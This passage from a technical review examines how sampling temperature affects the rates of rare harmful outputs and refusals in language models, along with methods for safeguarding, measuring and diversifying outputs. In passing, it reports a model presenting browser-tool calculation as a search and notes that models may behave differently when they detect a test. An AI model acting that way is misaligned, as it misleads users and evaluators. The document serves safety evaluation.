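Howard and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-7B more closely. With greedy decoding, the model refused 91 harmful JailbreakBench prompts, and 87 of those refusals began with the same few words of apology. At T = 2, 57% of samples repeated the first four tokens of the greedy answer, 19% opened with a refusal in other words, and 24% did not open with a recognizable refusal.

Most answers without a standard refusal opening still refuse, but in less common wording. Across all the harmful prompts that the model had refused under greedy decoding, the share of samples with a standard refusal opening fell from 72.5% at T = 1 to 47.3% at T = 2, but coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%.

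In all seven models, a simple classifier applied to the internal state at the last token of the prompt could predict almost perfectly whether the greedy answer would be a refusal (AUROC above 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Temperature cannot change that state, because it acts only on the logits computed afterward. But every later token depends on the ones already drawn, so an unusual opening can change the rest of the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, one internal feature associated with refusals was active at 56% of the first four positions when a sample repeated the greedy opening, but at only 26% when the sample opened with a refusal in different words.

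The simplest case in the calculation, where one early step decides between refusing and complying, therefore describes this model only roughly. The model has many ways to refuse, and when sampling doesn't produce the most common one, it usually produces another.

### Returning the greedy refusal

Since greedy refusals are so uniform, a program can recognize most of them from their first few tokens. Howard and colleagues use this in their method, refusal-gated decoding. The software starts a greedy answer and compares the text with a list of known refusal openings after each token. As soon as the text matches none of them, the software discards that draft and samples an answer from the original prompt at the chosen temperature. If the text keeps matching, it completes the greedy refusal and returns it.

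A prompt that passes the check gets an answer from the same distribution as before, because the text generated for the check is discarded. The check adds little computation, since the software reuses its processing of the prompt and usually needs only one to three extra tokens. On average, the method preserved 98.3% of greedy refusals at T = 2. The share of refused prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%.

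Howard and colleagues compared the method with three ways of screening prompts. LlamaGuard-4 and Shieldstral are separate models that classify a prompt as safe or unsafe, and TPC is a small classifier that uses the internal state of the protected model. All three setups used greedy decoding for flagged prompts and sampling for the rest. A fourth alternative generates a full greedy answer first and samples only if that answer is not a refusal. The ranges in the table cover the seven models.

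| Method | Greedy refusals preserved at T = 2 (WildJailbreak) | Greedy non-refusals still sampled normally (JailbreakBench) | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 84.0–94.9% | 100% | none |
| LlamaGuard-4 | 90.6–96.7% | 86.5–93.5% | 4.5–18.7% |
| Shieldstral | 94.7–98.4% | 47.4–59.7% | 1.1–3.1% |
| TPC | 94.9–98.7% | 22.7–39.5% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Full greedy answer first | 95.2–99.1% | 98.7–100% | 93–99% |
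| Refusal-gated decoding | 95.2–99.1% | 98.7–100% | 2.2–4.3% |

Shieldstral and TPC preserve about as many refusals, but they also send many prompts to greedy decoding that the model would have answered. The answers to those prompts lose the variety that the high temperature was meant to provide. On Llama-3.1-8B, Howard and colleagues also tried SafeDecoding, which uses a safety-trained model to steer the first two tokens. It preserved 99.7% of the greedy refusals on JailbreakBench, but the model answered only 34% of the harmless prompts, compared with 86% under refusal-gated decoding.

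A variant of refusal-gated decoding skips the greedy check when a classifier of the model's internal state is confident either way. It adds at most 0.5% to the response time, although for six of the seven models the measured time excludes running the classifier.

The method protects only prompts that the model refuses under greedy decoding. On the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, greedy refusal rates ranged from 73.7% to 88.3%, so for some models about a quarter of those prompts get no protection. When the greedy answer is harmless but not a refusal, sampling still produces harmful answers as often as before. In the earlier calculation, the method lowers the risk for refused queries to its zero-temperature level and leaves it at the high-temperature level for all others.

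The check also misses some greedy refusals, including 20% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, mostly because they open by changing the subject or objecting to the request. About a fifth of the samples drawn after these misses were not refusals. The check also preserves mistaken refusals. At T = 2, the models answered 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points fewer of the harmless prompts with the check than under ordinary sampling.

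### Failure rates between zero and one

A temperature of 2 is higher than most deployments use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested lower settings by repeatedly sampling Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, on the same safety prompts. The failure rate was 5.5% at T = 0 (greedy decoding), 6.8% at T = 0.7 and 7.6% at T = 1. Moving from T = 1 to T = 0 would have removed only about a quarter of the failures. The rest occur even under greedy decoding, which matches the calculation's predicted limit on what lowering the temperature can achieve.

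Broadwater's failure count includes much more than harmful answers. The judge, a language model, could label an answer as harmful, as gibberish or as a non-refusal, and any of these labels counted as a failure. The judge's instructions required an explicit refusal of any harmful request, so an answer that changed the subject or offered a harmless alternative also counted.

The earlier rise in failures did not reappear in a second experiment with four models and 90 other prompts. Between T = 0 and T = 0.8, the failure rate stayed roughly flat for GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B, and fell from about 8% to about 3% for GPT-OSS 20B. At T = 0, 6.1% of GPT-OSS 20B's answers were gibberish, while only 1.7% were harmful answers or non-refusals. A decline in gibberish must therefore account for most of the drop, which does not show that the model became less willing to help with harmful requests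 at a higher temperature.

The choice of prompts had a larger effect than temperature. At T = 0, Gemma 3N E4B failed on 5.5% of answers in the first experiment and 19.5% in the second.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request with five random seeds, the numbers that start the random draw, at each of four temperatures and with truncation turned off. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen counts a request as a flip if its five answers do not all get the same label.

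| T | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

On average, the flip rate rose from 7.8% at T = 0 to 19.4% at T = 1. But a flip can be toward compliance or toward refusal, and the compliance rate did not rise with the flip rate. Full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0% of answers. Larsen suggests that answers at higher temperatures may be less coherent and so fail to address the request. Another possible reason is that a higher temperature lowers the probability of the most likely answer, which is the harmful one for some borderline requests.

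Many of the unstable requests concern copyright. Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of the model's 20 answers had the same label, and sorted the requests into categories by keyword. Llama-3.1-8B was unstable on 89% of the 112 copyright requests, 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. The overall flip rate is therefore of little use to a provider worried mainly about the gravest harms.

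The measured rate of full compliance also depends on the judge. For two of the models, Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the same 35,005 answers. The two judges' labels matched for 89.1% of them, but Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled 8.3% as full compliance and Llama 3.1 70B labeled 5.6%. That difference is larger than the increase in failures that Broadwater found between T = 0 and T = 1.

### Why temperature zero still varies

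Even at T = 0, between 5% and 12% of Larsen's requests flipped, depending on the model, partly because the text itself varied between seeds. Llama-3.1-8B gave exactly the same answer with all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for only 17.6%.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces such differences to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor adds many partial results in parallel, in an order that can depend on how many other users' requests are in the same batch. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different logits on different runs.

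Rounding error usually doesn't change the answer, because the top token leads by more than the error. But when two tokens are nearly tied, the error can swap them. Every later token is computed from the new text, so a single swap can lead to an entirely different answer.

Engineers can remove this variation with software that always adds numbers in the same order. Joshi and colleagues report that this slows the model down, and argue against making identical output the default goal because it hides how a model's answers vary. Even this software cannot guarantee the same answer if the provider later changes the hardware or updates the model.

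At T = 0, rounding can change which token is picked only when the leading tokens are almost equally likely. It cannot make greedy decoding pick a token with a one-in-a-million probability over one with 99%. Repeating a greedy test can therefore produce a few leading answers, but it does not reveal the rare answers that appear at higher temperatures.

The other reason for flips at T = 0 is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1 and could give different labels to the same text. Among requests with five identical greedy answers, it did so for 1 of 643 from Llama-3.1-8B and 9 of 154 from Qwen2.5-7B. If the Qwen2.5-7B rate of 5.8% held for all 876 requests, the judge alone would cause about 51 of the 81 flips that Larsen found for that model at T = 0. This estimate is rough because requests with identical answers may not be typical, but it suggests that flip rates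 of a few percent reflect the judge's inconsistency as much as the model's.

### Guaranteed lower bounds on rare answers

These experiments drew at most about a hundred answers per prompt at each temperature, too few to detect a risk of one in a million. Nazeri and colleagues compute probabilities directly instead of counting answers. They treat all possible answers to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds one token. Multiplying the token probabilities along a path gives the exact probability of reaching any point on it.

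The full tree is far too large to explore, so the algorithm expands only the parts that look promising:

1. It picks the unfinished answer with the highest score. The score favors beginnings that are probable and whose internal state in the model resembles that of harmful answers.
2. It extends this beginning by each of the 10 or 20 most likely next tokens.
3. It passes each new beginning to the judge. If the judge finds one harmful, the algorithm adds its probability to a running total and does not extend it further.
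4. When half the computing budget is gone, it stops branching and extends the most promising beginnings with the most likely tokens.

The total can never exceed the true risk. If B is the set of harmful beginnings found so far, then

$$\sum_{b \in B} p_T(b \mid c) \le Q_T(c)$$

The algorithm never counts an answer twice, because it doesn't extend a beginning that is already harmful. A poor search lowers the total, but the total is still a valid lower bound. This guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy and on the earlier assumption that later text cannot undo a harmful beginning.

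Nazeri and colleagues applied this to several dangerous requests with a budget of only 1,000 tokens per setting. The table gives the bounds for two of the requests, one put to Llama 3.2 3B and one to Microsoft's Phi-4, when the algorithm kept 10 tokens at each step. In both cases, the judge only checked whether the answer contained certain words. The power-law columns start from the lowest temperature with a bound above zero and show what the bound would be at the other temperatures if the risk came from a single choice between two tokens.

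| T | 1/T | Llama: lower bound | Llama: power law | Phi-4: lower bound | Phi-4: power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0 | – |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.4 × 10⁻²³ | 5.1 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 1.0 | 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

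Plotting the logarithm of the probability against 1/T turns the power law into a straight line whose steepness equals the logit gap. The Phi-4 bounds stay within a factor of two of such a line, with a gap of about 31, while growing by almost 20 orders of magnitude. The harmful answers that the search found for Phi-4 begin with an odd, very unlikely token, after which the model complies. This is close to the case of a single early choice, for which the power law is exact.

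The Llama bounds are close to a line at first but flatten as the temperature rises. The slope is about −8 between T = 0.2 and T = 0.4 and −5 between T = 0.6 and T = 0.8, and at T = 1 the bound is nearly 500 times lower than the power law predicts. The harmful answers found for this request consist of ordinary sentences. Raising the temperature makes the less likely words in such a text more probable, but it lowers the probability of every word that was the model's first choice. It also spreads the risk over more wordings, so a search with a fixed budget finds a smaller share of them.

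A lower bound places no limit on how high the true risk can be, so these bounds cannot show whether the risk levels off. The small drop between T = 0.8 and T = 1 disappears when the algorithm keeps 20 tokens per step instead of 10. For another request to the same Llama model, the bounds do not rise steadily with temperature. At the five temperatures from T = 0.2 to T = 1, they are 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, 5.4 × 10⁻⁸, 9.2 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. The true risk could still be highest at T = 1.

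Direct sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers to the first Llama request. At T = 1, this put the upper limit on the risk at 5.2%, with 95% confidence. Together, the two methods place the risk between about one in 2.4 million and one in 19. This range shows that the risk is above zero, but it is too wide to use for choosing a temperature.

### Why averages hardly move

The small changes in failure rates are compatible with the huge changes in the lower bounds because the prompts with the highest risk mostly determine the average. Suppose a model always fails on 5 of 100 test prompts, and on each of the other 95 the odds of a harmful answer are one in a million at T = 1. By the power law, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 makes a harmful answer about 9,000 times as likely on those 95 prompts, but raises the average failure rate only from 5% to 5.002%.

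Safety benchmarks contain many borderline prompts for which the risk of a harmful answer is several percent or more, and risks that large grow only modestly with temperature. Ordinary traffic contains few such prompts, so rare harmful answers that hardly affect a benchmark average can make up a much larger share of the harm after release.

The 10,000-sample test by Angell and colleagues sampled only at T = 1. The same test at a lower temperature could easily miss rare harmful answers. If a risk of 10⁻⁴ at T = 1 follows the power law, it drops to about two in a million at T = 0.7, and the test would then find a harmful answer in only about one of every 50 runs.

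## What higher temperature gains in variety, and other ways to get it

A writer who asks for ten story ideas wants ten different ones. Developers who use one model to write training data for another gain little from a thousand nearly identical examples. On a math problem, a program can sample many solutions and take the most common final answer, which helps only if the solutions don't all contain the same mistake. A provider with a billion users may also want to avoid giving them all the same business slogan or the same view of a disputed question. Raising the temperature is the traditional way to get this variety, but most of the evidence shows small gains. Prompts that ask for several different answers usually produce more variety.

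### Measuring variety

The simplest measures of variety use wording, such as the share of distinct words in a set of answers. Measures of meaning use embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have nothing in common. A person or a language model can also label the main idea of each answer and count the distinct ideas.

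Wording and meaning can move in opposite directions. Here are two sets of metaphors for time:

- Set A: "Time is a river that never turns back." "Like a stream, the hours run only one way." "Our days flow past us toward the sea." "The years carry us along as water carries a leaf."
- Set B: "Time is a river." "Time is a thief." "Time is a candle." "Time is a train."

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
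| Distinct words | 30 of 35 (86%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Ideas | 1 | 4 |

Set A looks twice as varied by wording, but it contains only one idea. The same pattern occurs in real models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with a version trained further to reason and answer questions. On story prompts, the trained version's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance between the meanings of its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

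The Vendi score turns embedding similarities into an effective number of different answers. It divides the table of pairwise similarities by the number of answers, takes the eigenvalues λ of the result and computes the exponential of their entropy:

$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

Identical answers give a score of 1, and n completely unrelated answers give n. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and count as 1.38 answers.

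For problems with a correct solution, the usual measure is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, often called pass@k. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability a, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − a)^k, the same formula as for at least one harmful answer. If all k attempts are identical, pass@k is no higher than the success rate of one attempt.

### What temperature delivers

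In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) prompted Llama 2-Chat 70B, now an old model, with "Write a story." They generated 100 stories at each of seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2, with top-k set to 50. The high-temperature stories were hardly further in meaning from the story produced by greedy decoding than the low-temperature ones were.

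Thirty-six people then rated a smaller set of 31 stories on five-point scales. For each increase of 1 in temperature, novelty rose by 0.31 points and coherence fell by 0.24. Raising the temperature from near 0 to 2 would add about 0.6 points of novelty and reduce coherence by about 0.5 points. Both estimates are about twice their standard errors, and all the stories came from one prompt, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger.

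In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested much higher temperatures on a newer model, GPT-OSS-120B. They sampled 128 answers per prompt and, to keep gibberish from counting as variety, computed the Vendi score only over answers with at least 95% of the average quality of ordinary sampling. For image generation, the model expanded a short request into a detailed caption, and the score measured the variety of the resulting pictures.

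| Sampling | Chat | Creative writing | Image generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 2.41 | 5.25 | 4.01 |
| T = 3, top-k 10 | 3.28 | 3.07 | 4.66 |
| T = 3, top-k 20 | 3.46 | 0.44 | 4.93 |
| T = 5, top-k 10 | 3.19 | 0.31 | 4.90 |
| T = 5, top-k 20 | 2.15 | 0.03 | 4.99 |

Variety rose by at most 44% in chat and 24% in image generation. Creative writing lost variety at every higher setting. Since even one acceptable story gives a Vendi score of 1, an average of 0.03 means almost no prompt produced an acceptable story.

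The temperature at which text breaks down depends on truncation. With top-k at 50, Llama 2's stories lost coherence only gradually up to T = 2. But in the pilot by Howard and colleagues, which used only top-p at 0.9, Llama-3.1-8B mostly produced gibberish at T = 1.5.

The main experiments in *Gacha Decoding* did not test for harmful answers. Under the power law, though, a harmful token with odds of one in a million at T = 1 has odds of one in 100 at T = 3, if truncation keeps it. So the 36% gain in chat variety from T = 3 with top-k at 10 could come with a 10,000-fold rise in the odds of such a token.

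### How similar models' answers are

Raising the temperature adds little variety if a model's likely answers all express the same idea. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended queries, at T = 1 with top-p at 0.9. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same query was above 0.8. At T = 2 with min-p at 0.1, 61.2% of pairs of answers still exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

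For comparison, Jiang and colleagues note that answers to unrelated queries have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that answers to the same query share a topic and format, so they will look similar even when their ideas differ. Using answers from the original study, they found that pairs expressing different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity.

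Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody measured how varied people's answers would be. "Time is a river" is an ancient human metaphor, and people might choose it just as often. But the paper's own count confirms that models favor it heavily, since 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models at T = 1 used a river. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23, and it fell to 1.86 when the researchers excluded answers that offered several metaphors.

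### Several attempts at one problem

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model got 56% right in one attempt, and taking the most common of its 16 answers added about 24 points. The version trained to reason got 93% right in one attempt, and taking its most common answer added only 0.4 points because its 16 answers were nearly the same. The less varied model is still the better choice for these problems, since its single attempt is right more often than the base model's most common answer.

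Voting can also lower accuracy. It did so for every model on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

All these answers were sampled at T = 0.6, so the experiment does not show what a higher temperature would add to a vote. But in *Control the Temperature*, high temperatures reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on math problems under every truncation rule tested.

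### How training narrows the distribution

The base version of Olmo 3 gave the equivalent of about 3.4 different answers in 16 samples, averaged over 15 tasks. After full training, this fell to about 1.8. Karouzos and colleagues measured the change in average distance between answers at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value:

| Version | Training on example answers | Training on preferred answers | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
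|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The example answers for the Think version came from only two other models, which may explain why it lost so much variety early on. Versions that skipped the first two stages kept 93% of the variety on average, but solved only 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems.

Some of the lost variety was in incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a programming test, but 83% remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format.

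Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that human raters cause some of the narrowing by preferring familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct and found that raters tended to judge the more typical answer as more helpful. They model the rating as the answer's true quality r plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Training then maximizes the rating, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. If π is the base model's distribution, the best solution is

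$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as applying a temperature of T = 1/γ to the probabilities of whole answers. If α equals β, training in effect lowers the base model's temperature to T = 0.5, and sampling at T = 2 seems a natural way to undo this.

But raising the temperature also weakens the effect of training on quality and safety. Raising the whole formula to the power 1/γ restores the base model's probabilities and replaces r/β with r/(α + β). Suppose training made a harmful answer e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, times less likely than an equally typical safe one. If α equals β, sampling whole answers at T = 2 reduces that factor to e⁷, or about 1,100. Ordinary software applies temperature token by token, so the exact numbers would differ, but it can't limit the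 higher temperature to choices between equally good answers, where more variety does no harm.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot fix the narrowing on their own. Their evidence is that variety did not recover when they suppressed the model's reasoning before its answer. They didn't vary the temperature or ask the model for different answers, so their result does not rule out the methods below.

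### Min-p and its critics

Min-p is a truncation rule intended to make high temperatures usable. Howard and colleagues credit it and similar rules with preventing the breakdown in coherence that used to make high temperatures impractical. This doesn't establish whether min-p gives more variety than other rules at the same quality.

The developers cited their own human evaluations in support of that stronger claim. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, a reanalysis found that the first evaluation had omitted a third of the collected scores and that its statistical tests did not hold up. With all the scores included, min-p showed no advantage in quality, variety or the trade-off between them. A second evaluation by the developers showed no advantage either. Schaeffer also led the reanalysis, so this account of it is not independent. But *Control the Temperature* reports a similar result on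 math problems, where min-p, top-p, top-k and two other methods followed much the same curve of accuracy against variety, with none clearly better than the rest.

None of these studies estimates how often very rare harmful answers occur under min-p, and no such estimate appears to exist. A provider that adopts min-p to raise the temperature would have to measure that rate itself.

### Heating only some positions

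*Control the Temperature* proposes selective sampling, which uses greedy decoding where a random draw is likely to cause a mistake and a high temperature elsewhere. It defines the risk of sampling after a partial answer x as

$$\text{risk}(x) = R(x) - E_v\,[R(x, v)]$$

R(x) is 1 if continuing x greedily leads to the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The second term is the average result after drawing the next token v at random and then continuing greedily. If 30% of draws in the middle of a calculation pick a wrong number that ruins the answer, the risk is 0.3. A small classifier learns to predict from the model's internal state which positions are risky.

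With Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of math problems, selective sampling gave a better trade-off between accuracy and variety than min-p alone. The difference was small up to T = 0.5 and larger at higher temperatures. Variety was measured by distinct word sequences among correct solutions, so the gain may be in wording rather than in solution method.

The researchers tested for wrong answers, not harmful ones, so there is no measured rate of rare harmful outputs for this method. Replacing "correct" with "harmless" in the definition would not make the method safe. If a token with a probability of one in a million leads to a harmful answer, the risk at that position is only one in a million, and a classifier would treat the position as safe to sample at high temperature. The training labels also come from trying only the most likely next tokens, which would leave out the rare ones. Selective sampling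 for safety would need a measure that gives much more weight to rare, severe outcomes.

### Asking for different answers

A trained model can often describe alternatives that it almost never samples. In an example from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked to sample a digit chose 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. *Sample What You Say* (2026) summarizes the broader finding that instruction-tuned models can correctly describe the distribution they should sample from, but their samples collapse to one answer, and this worsens at every stage of training.

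Requesting several answers in one prompt can use this knowledge, because the earlier answers are in the model's context and it can avoid repeating them. Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, also has the model give the probability of each answer. The table compares averages over several models. The scores for poems, stories and jokes are 100 times one minus the average similarity, and the last row gives the share of known correct answers that appeared in 100 responses to questions such as "Name a US state."

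| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Questions with many answers | 10% | 64% | 67% |

When asked to name one US state at a time, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 times out of 100. With verbalized sampling, it answered "California" five times and named 20 different states.

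The list alone accounts for 59% to 95% of the gains in the table. Other researchers doubt that the probabilities help at all. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the possible answers to simple questions when the user's message asked for all of them, up to 50, and 68.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. Most of that difference came from where the instruction was placed, since a plain request reached only 68.1% in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Geng and colleagues also found that plain lists often beat verbalized sampling once they had tuned the number of answers per list.

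Rewording a request for a single answer seems to add less variety. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models to write as a poet who avoids clichés. The answers spread out much more in embedding space, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, an increase that was not statistically significant.

Geng and colleagues' own method, Gacha decoding, uses an external random number generator to choose among options the model lists. For a story, the model first names the decisions to make, such as setting and main character. It lists options for the first decision, the generator picks one, and the model then lists options for the next decision based on that choice. Finally, it writes the story from the completed plan. On GPT-OSS-120B, Gacha decoding gave a Vendi score of 10.1 for chat and 9.4 for creative writing, against 2.4 and 5.3 for ordinary sampling at T = 1, but it needs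 many more model calls per answer. When Claude Opus 4.8 picked from its own lists instead of using the generator, its score for chat fell from 10.6 to 5.3.

Prompting methods can produce varied outputs without a high temperature, and outputs from Gacha decoding stay varied even with greedy decoding. Prompting methods can also be used when the temperature can't be changed. Geng and colleagues could not change it for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 in thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it answers.

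Only verbalized sampling comes with a safety test. *Verbalized Sampling* reports results for six models on 353 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT. On average, the models refused 98.22% of the time with ordinary prompts and 97.45% with the basic version of the method, a difference that was not statistically significant. A test of this size can rule out a large rise in common failures, but it would miss a rise from one in a billion to one in a million. The method also lets a user ask for answers with a probability below a threshold such as 1%, which directs the model toward its own unlikely answers. The safety results do not show the effect of that threshold.

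Lists also give a provider more answers to check. If each of five candidates has a risk p, a response that shows all five has a risk of up to 5p, even at the same temperature.

No one has published how often Gacha decoding produces rare harmful outputs. Using it with greedy decoding would not reduce its risk to that of a single greedy answer. For example, five decisions with ten options each produce 100,000 possible plans, and each plan is in effect a different query. If the greedy answer to one of them is harmful, one in 100,000 users who make that request will receive it.

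## Estimating a tail rate by direct sampling

A rate of harmful outputs published for one combination of model, temperature and prompts does not carry over to a different combination, so a provider has to measure its own. The simplest way is direct sampling, in which the provider draws answers from the model exactly as it will run and counts the harmful ones.

1. Define the harmful event, and fix the judge, its instructions and its threshold.
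2. Copy the deployed settings, including the temperature, the truncation rule, the order in which the software applies them, and the system prompt.
3. Draw queries at random from realistic traffic.
4. Sample one or more answers to each query.
5. Count the answers that the judge flags, and check them.
6. Report the count, the numbers of queries and answers, and an interval for the rate.

The definition of failure comes before sampling because a tester who has already seen the answers could choose one that gives a low rate. The definition can also change how models compare. In Broadwater's second experiment, at T = 0, Gemma 3N E4B failed about 4 times as often as GPT-OSS 20B if only harmful answers counted. The ratio was 11 if non-refusals counted too, and 2.5 if gibberish counted as well.

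### Realistic queries

The best source of queries is recent traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses it. OpenAI took a uniform random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and generated the next answer with the new model. A language-model judge checked these answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, OpenAI ran the same judge on real traffic and compared the rates.

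The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for using the browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the production software. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. An interval calculated from the count covers only sampling error, so it would not have shown that the forecast could be off by a factor of 21.

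Overall, the simulation was about as accurate as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

Outside testers rarely have access to production traffic. Estimates based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent ChatGPT traffic. Real conversations also look less like tests, which matters because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of production conversations.

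However, realistic traffic contains few harmful answers. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a failure that occurs once in 10 million; the chance is about 10%.

### When the count is zero

If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent draws contain no harmful answer is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

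$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Three million draws without a harmful answer therefore support a rate below one in a million. Keeping the yearly chance of any harmful answer below 1% requires a tail rate of 10⁻¹⁴. Supporting that rate would take 300 trillion draws without one, more than 300 years of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic.

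A model can meet the target and still fail this test. If its true rate is one in two million, three million draws will include at least one harmful answer 78% of the time. To have a 90% chance of producing no harmful answers, the model needs a true rate of about one in 28 million. A tester who discards failed runs and starts again will eventually get a passing run by luck, so the report has to include every draw.

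The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, works for any count. For x harmful answers in n draws, the lower limit is the rate at which x or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Nazeri and colleagues give the equations, here for 95% confidence:

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_{\text{low}}^{\,k}(1-p_{\text{low}})^{n-k}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_{\text{high}}^{\,k}(1-p_{\text{high}})^{n-k}=0.025$$

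| Harmful answers in 10 million draws | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 15 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

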